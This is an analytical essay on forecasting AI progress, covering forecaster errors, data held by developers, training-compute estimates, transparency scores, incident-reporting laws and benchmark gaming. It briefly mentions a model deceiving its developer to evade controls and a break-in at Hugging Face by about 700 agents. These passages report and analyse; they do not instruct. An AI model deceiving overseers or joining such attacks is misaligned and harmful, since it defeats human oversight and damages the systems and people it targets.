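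FRI misread one of its own questions. It asked LEAP panelists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which FRI first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected that a predicted vote share is not a probability, and FRI corrected the report. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario should answer 23%, even though she is certain that most of the panel will not choose it.

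The choice of questions also affects how accurate forecasters look. AI Digest's organisers wanted to track the kind of progress described in *AI 2027*, so about half of their survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research. Respondents can extrapolate from past benchmark scores. Epoch AI suggests that they did worse on real-world effects partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer. The same 421 people would have looked much less skilled in a survey mostly about revenue and public opinion.

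Very few questions have resolved so far. Among the clear misses on numerical questions about AI, eight forecasts were too low (the four from 2022 and those for LiveCodeBench, Cybench, OSWorld and revenue) and two were too high (SWE-bench Verified and public concern). If errors in both directions were equally likely and independent, at least eight of the ten would be underestimates about 5% of the time. But the eight underestimates share causes, so the evidence for a general bias is weaker than that figure implies. The evidence also comes from a period in which AI progress sped up, and the same forecasters might overestimate progress over the next few years if it slows.

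The next large group of FRI's tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance of happening and experts 9%. The question relies on Bostrom's judgment to avoid a dispute over the definition.

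## The data that forecasts need and who holds them

Most forecasting questions about AI can resolve only if someone measures the outcome and publishes it, and often the only people who can do so work for the companies concerned. The table lists the main indicators. The denominator is the number that a count is divided by to give a rate, such as the number of firms that answered a survey.

| Indicator | Measurement | Denominator | Holder of the data | How often | Public? |
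|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Combined benchmark scores | None | Epoch AI | As new models appear | Yes |
| Task horizon | Length of software task completed at 50% success | METR's task set | METR | For selected models | Results only |
| Training compute | FLOP per model | None | Developers | At release, if ever | Rarely for closed models |
| Firms using AI | Firms that report use in the past two weeks | Firms that respond | US Census Bureau | Every two weeks | Yes |
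| Firms paying for AI | Customers with a payment to an AI company | Ramp's business customers | Ramp | Monthly | Totals only |
| Amount of use | Queries, tokens or users | All use of AI | Developers | Irregularly | Selected figures |
| Revenue | Annualised dollars | None | Developers | Irregularly | Partly, often through leaks |
| Recorded incidents | Entries in a database | Amount of use | AI Incident Database, OECD | Continuously | Entries yes, denominator no |
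| AI's share of AI research | Work that a model leads | A company's research work | The company | Irregularly | Totals only |

Outsiders know most about capability, because anyone with access to a model can test it. Incident databases count harms, but calculating a rate of harm also requires usage figures, which developers hold and seldom share. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) examined 13 companies and found that none gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. Developers also choose when to release a figure, and probably prefer to do so when it is flattering.

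Researchers can sometimes get usage data from users instead. Epoch AI has a dataset drawn from the ChatGPT histories of 5,000 American survey panelists, from December 2022 to December 2025. Because the size of the panel is known, researchers can calculate use per person. But the data cover only ChatGPT and only people willing to share their histories, and they leave out firms that run AI models inside their own software.

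### Training compute

The developers of the leading closed models now keep their training compute secret. Of the 13 companies, only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute for their main model's final training run. The companies whose models probably used the most compute were the least open.

Disclosure seems no better for closed models released in 2026. In its comparison of open and closed models, Epoch AI lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, without a compute figure and labels the entry "Unverified". According to a reply in the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, compute data are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones.

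Outsiders can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the training time and the share of that speed the developer achieves. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, the training would use 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that pretraining achieves 15 to 35% of full speed, which would reduce the total to between 2.3 and 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It assumes 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning. Outsiders rarely know the chips or the dates exactly, and even those who did would be unsure of the total by a factor of two or more.

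Epoch AI labels its compute figures by their likely error. A "confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within 10 and a "speculative" one within 30. If frontier training compute grows fourfold a year, those errors equal about 10 months, 20 months and two and a half years of growth. A planner with a speculative figure for today's best model may therefore be less certain of the current level of frontier compute than of how much it will grow in two years.

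Secrecy also makes it harder to decide which models belong in the trend. Epoch AI defines a frontier model in its database as one that was in the top ten by training compute when it was released, and outsiders can't rank models this way when developers withhold the figures.

Estimates for whole companies are better. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives a median estimate that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. But forecasters can infer little about any one model from a company's total, because roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving users, and a company with a million H100s could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

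### A transparency score that fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies a point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14. In the areas that matter most to forecasters, companies earned 26% of the available points for compute, 25% for usage data and 29% for the effects of their models.

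Much of the fall could come from changes in the index. Only nine of the 100 criteria stayed the same between the two editions, and 55 were completely new. Wan and colleagues also made some criteria stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of what its model can do, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and all three scored below average. Extending the line from 58 to 41 to make a forecast would repeat the mistake of joining the two Census series.

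Individual disclosures are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The number of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 14 to 7.

IBM disclosed every item about how it built its model, including the compute and the cost, so a developer can be this open if it chooses. Wan and colleagues conclude that openness depends mostly on how much priority a company gives it. But IBM is a weak precedent for the leading laboratories. It put the cost of its model at about $10 million, and a company that spends far more has more to lose by showing competitors how it built its model.

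### Publishing results task by task

Twelve of the 13 companies published test scores for their models, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat the tests. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

In a 2023 article in *Science*, Burnell and colleagues argued that researchers should publish the result for every test item as well as the average. Forecasters could then count the items that two models both fail, which average scores don't reveal.

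Task-level results also let people correct a series of scores when a test turns out to be faulty. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, or about 404 of 500 problems, and OpenAI's audit later found about 82 problems whose tests reject correct solutions. If a forecaster dropped those problems but had only the total score, the corrected score could be anywhere from 77% to 97%, depending on how many of the 82 the model had passed. With the result for each problem, the forecaster could correct the score in minutes and do the same for every earlier model.

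Publishing the list would take a developer almost no work, since it already has the results. A more serious worry is that test questions and answers will leak into training data. A developer can avoid this by giving each question a code number and publishing only the number and the mark.

### An indicator that a company rates itself

Sarma and colleagues think the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research. They think AI laboratories are best placed to track it, and that outsiders' guesses from indirect signals would be far less reliable. They also expect laboratories to be reluctant to share this data because of competition and possible regulation.

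Anthropic nevertheless published a figure of this kind in September 2026. According to its R&D Automation Index, Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Anthropic defined "leads", holds the records of the work, and used its own models to rate them, as it acknowledged.

A change in the rating method could move the index even if nobody worked any differently. Suppose the model that rates the work misses a fifth of the tasks that Claude leads. The true share would then be 32.5% rather than 26%. If Anthropic replaced this rater with one that misses only a tenth, the index would rise to 29%. The index also depends on how Anthropic divides research into tasks and weights them. For example, a hundred small code fixes and one decision about what to study next could count as 101 equal tasks, or the decision could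 count for half of the work.

These choices matter because governments may tie plans to such figures. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. If February's figure is taken as 1%, a straight line through Anthropic's two figures reaches 50% in early 2027, while a logistic curve reaches it in October 2026. But crossing 50% on this index might not meet the condition, because a model could lead work that still takes a lot of human time. The result would also describe only one company.

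### What the law will supply

New laws oblige AI companies to report some serious incidents to the authorities, which could give forecasters a record that doesn't depend on journalists.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | From | Public totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | National market surveillance authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | December 2027 or August 2028 | None required |
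| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Developers | EU AI Office and national authorities | Without undue delay | August 2025 | None required |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | January 2026 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 | Yearly report by the office |

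An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now start in December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Reports on the first group will not cover a full calendar year until 2028.

Developers of general-purpose models can follow the EU's code of practice to meet their duties. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that the code's third draft called for developers to report the chain of events behind an incident and analyse its root causes. The EU had not yet described how to do such an analysis or what information to use. If each company does this analysis differently, forecasters will struggle to sort the reports by cause.

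Differing definitions will also make incident totals hard to compare. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU's definition of a serious incident is based mainly on harm that has already happened. California's also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The same event could count in California but not in the EU.

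Such wording might keep the break-in at Hugging Face, an attack by about 700 agents, out of California's total. The attack caused no known deaths or injuries, which two of the state's four categories require. Whether it could fall under the deception category would depend partly on whether a test of hacking skills counts as a test designed to elicit deception.

New York originally planned to tie reporting to critical harm, such as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. The count would probably have been zero in most years. The final version uses California's definition, so the two states' figures should be comparable. But adding them together would count many events twice, because the same few developers will often have to report the same event to both states.

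Even a complete count of such incidents would be small. If California received four reports one year and eight the next, the doubling would be weak evidence of growing danger, because 12 incidents falling at random across two equally dangerous years would put at least eight in the second year about 19% of the time. Near misses are more common, so tracking them would reveal a trend sooner. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries collect them systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Regulators will also be unable to calculate an incident rate from the reports unless they ask companies how much people use their systems.

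### Requirements for a testable forecast

Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters can reduce this shortage by writing forecasts that others can check. Such a forecast needs a fixed definition of the indicator, an archived copy of the data as they stood when the forecast was made, a simple baseline to beat, a prediction interval, a rule for resolving the question, and a published score at the end.

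Suppose that on 1 October 2026 a forecaster wants to predict how capable the best AI model will be a year later. She uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-6 Astra has reached 167, and thinks progress will be slightly faster than the recent trend of 15 points a year.

| Requirement | What she writes down |
|---|---|
| Definition | Highest general index score of any publicly released model, by Epoch's method of 1 October 2026 |
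| Archived data | Epoch's table and the benchmark scores behind it, saved that day |
| Baseline | The trend continues: 182 points, with an 80% interval from 176 to 188 |
| Her interval | 180 to 190, with 80% probability |
| Resolution rule | Models released by 30 September 2027, with scores from Epoch's table of 31 October |
| Published score | Interval scores for her forecast and the baseline, whatever the result |

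The baseline's interval comes from the random-walk formula, with about 2.4 years of history and an assumed typical shock of 4 points a year. The resolution rule allows an extra month because Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score. Without that month, a model released in late September might not have a score in time to count, even if it were the best in the world.

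She needs the archived copy because past values of the index change. Epoch AI fits the scores of all models together, so a new result for one model can slightly shift the others. OpenAI's o1 stood at 142.3 in one edition of the table and 142.7 in a later one. That revision is small, but the revenue figure that AI Digest's respondents started from later proved about a quarter too low. Backtesting a method on today's table also gives it information that nobody had at the time. Economists keep dated copies of official gross domestic product figures for the same reason.

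She scores the forecasts with Gneiting and Raftery's interval score, for which lower is better. For an 80% interval, the score is the interval's width plus ten times the outcome's distance outside it. If the outcome falls inside both intervals, hers scores 10 and the baseline's scores 12. Her narrower interval therefore has an advantage, but only if it contains the outcome.

### When the definition changes midway

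Epoch AI changed the index five weeks after that date. Its publications list, *Our latest work*, includes a report of 4 November 2026 on a move to a Bayesian model, which is meant to estimate uncertainty better and let people compare models directly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new method rates GPT-6 Astra at 161 instead of 167 and the best model of September 2027 at 177. If she uses the official figure, the outcome is 177, which is 3 points outside her interval, so she scores 40 and the baseline scores 12. If she instead adds the 16-point improvement on the new scale to the original 167, the outcome is 183, which is inside both intervals, so she scores 10 and beats the baseline. Who wins depends entirely on the rule for changes of method, and she has to write that rule before she knows which version favours her.

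Adding the improvement to the old starting value works only if a point represents the same improvement on both scales. Epoch AI originally set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but a new method could keep both values and still stretch the scale above 150. A safer rule is to apply the old method to the new benchmark results. Epoch AI offers its datasets for download, so this should be possible if the forecaster has also saved the old method. If it isn't, the fallback can be to compare the ratings of models that both methods have rated, and to cancel the question if they differ by more than a stated amount.

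Public forecasting questions usually leave more to judgement. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the official scores at the end of the year, even if Epoch revises its method. But if the meaning of the scores changes, the person who resolves the question may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous. Most of the answers are five-point ranges, so a shift of that size could change which answer is correct. The question matches one in a survey by AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* recommends registering forecasts in advance because the team found it useful in 2025.

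### Confidentiality, cost and gaming

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some data private. Competitors could learn from a developer's training compute, and chat logs contain users' secrets. But forecasters often don't need exact figures. If a developer rounded its training compute to the nearest power of three, the result would be within a factor of about 1.7 of the true value, a smaller margin of error than that of Epoch's most confident label.

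Incident logs are harder to publish safely. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep records of what an agent did, how it was built and which tools it used, and give investigators the relevant parts on request. Public databases usually lack the agent's written reasoning, which could explain why it went wrong. Under this proposal, the public would still not see this reasoning, but investigators could classify the causes of incidents and publish the totals for each.

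Sampling lets an auditor check a company's figure without reading everything. An auditor could pick 400 pieces of Anthropic's research work at random and have independent people judge whether Claude led each one. If the true share were 26%, random error would be about 4 points either way, so the auditor could detect a large bias in the company's own ratings. The auditor would have to draw the sample, because the company could pick pieces that support its figure.

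The public then has to trust the auditor, because a company can redact the evidence before publication, as Anthropic did with METR's report. Reuel and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes how to let outsiders verify audits and how to give access to data and user logs while protecting privacy. Until researchers solve these, an auditor's access is more useful to forecasters if the contract specifies which totals the auditor may publish.

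The time needed to collect the data is a more practical obstacle. The 2025 transparency index took its team a year, and one company declined to take part because its staff were too busy. AI can do some of this work. Wan and colleagues tested an AI agent on six companies that had not submitted reports. For each company, the agent found information that the human team had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 criteria, and missed information that the team had found on eight. The agent also returned irrelevant material, so experts had to check everything it found. Companies could reduce the work further by reporting a few figures every quarter in a fixed format instead of answering a hundred questions once a year.

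Publishing an indicator can also make it less reliable, because companies start working to improve the number. All five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, placed in the middle of the transparency ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can train for particular benchmarks, which would inflate their models' scores on its index.

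Several measures of the same ability are harder to game than one. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's task horizon. At that rate, a gain of 15 points a year corresponds to a doubling of the horizon every four months. If the index kept rising at this pace while the horizon stopped growing, forecasters would have reason to suspect that developers were training for the benchmarks in the index. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reports that the two measures were highly correlated until METR's measure saturated, so this check has become much less useful for the newest models.

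A new measure should therefore differ from the old ones in substance. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of an employee. That measure is expensive and covers one small organisation, but developers would find it difficult to train for tasks they have never seen.
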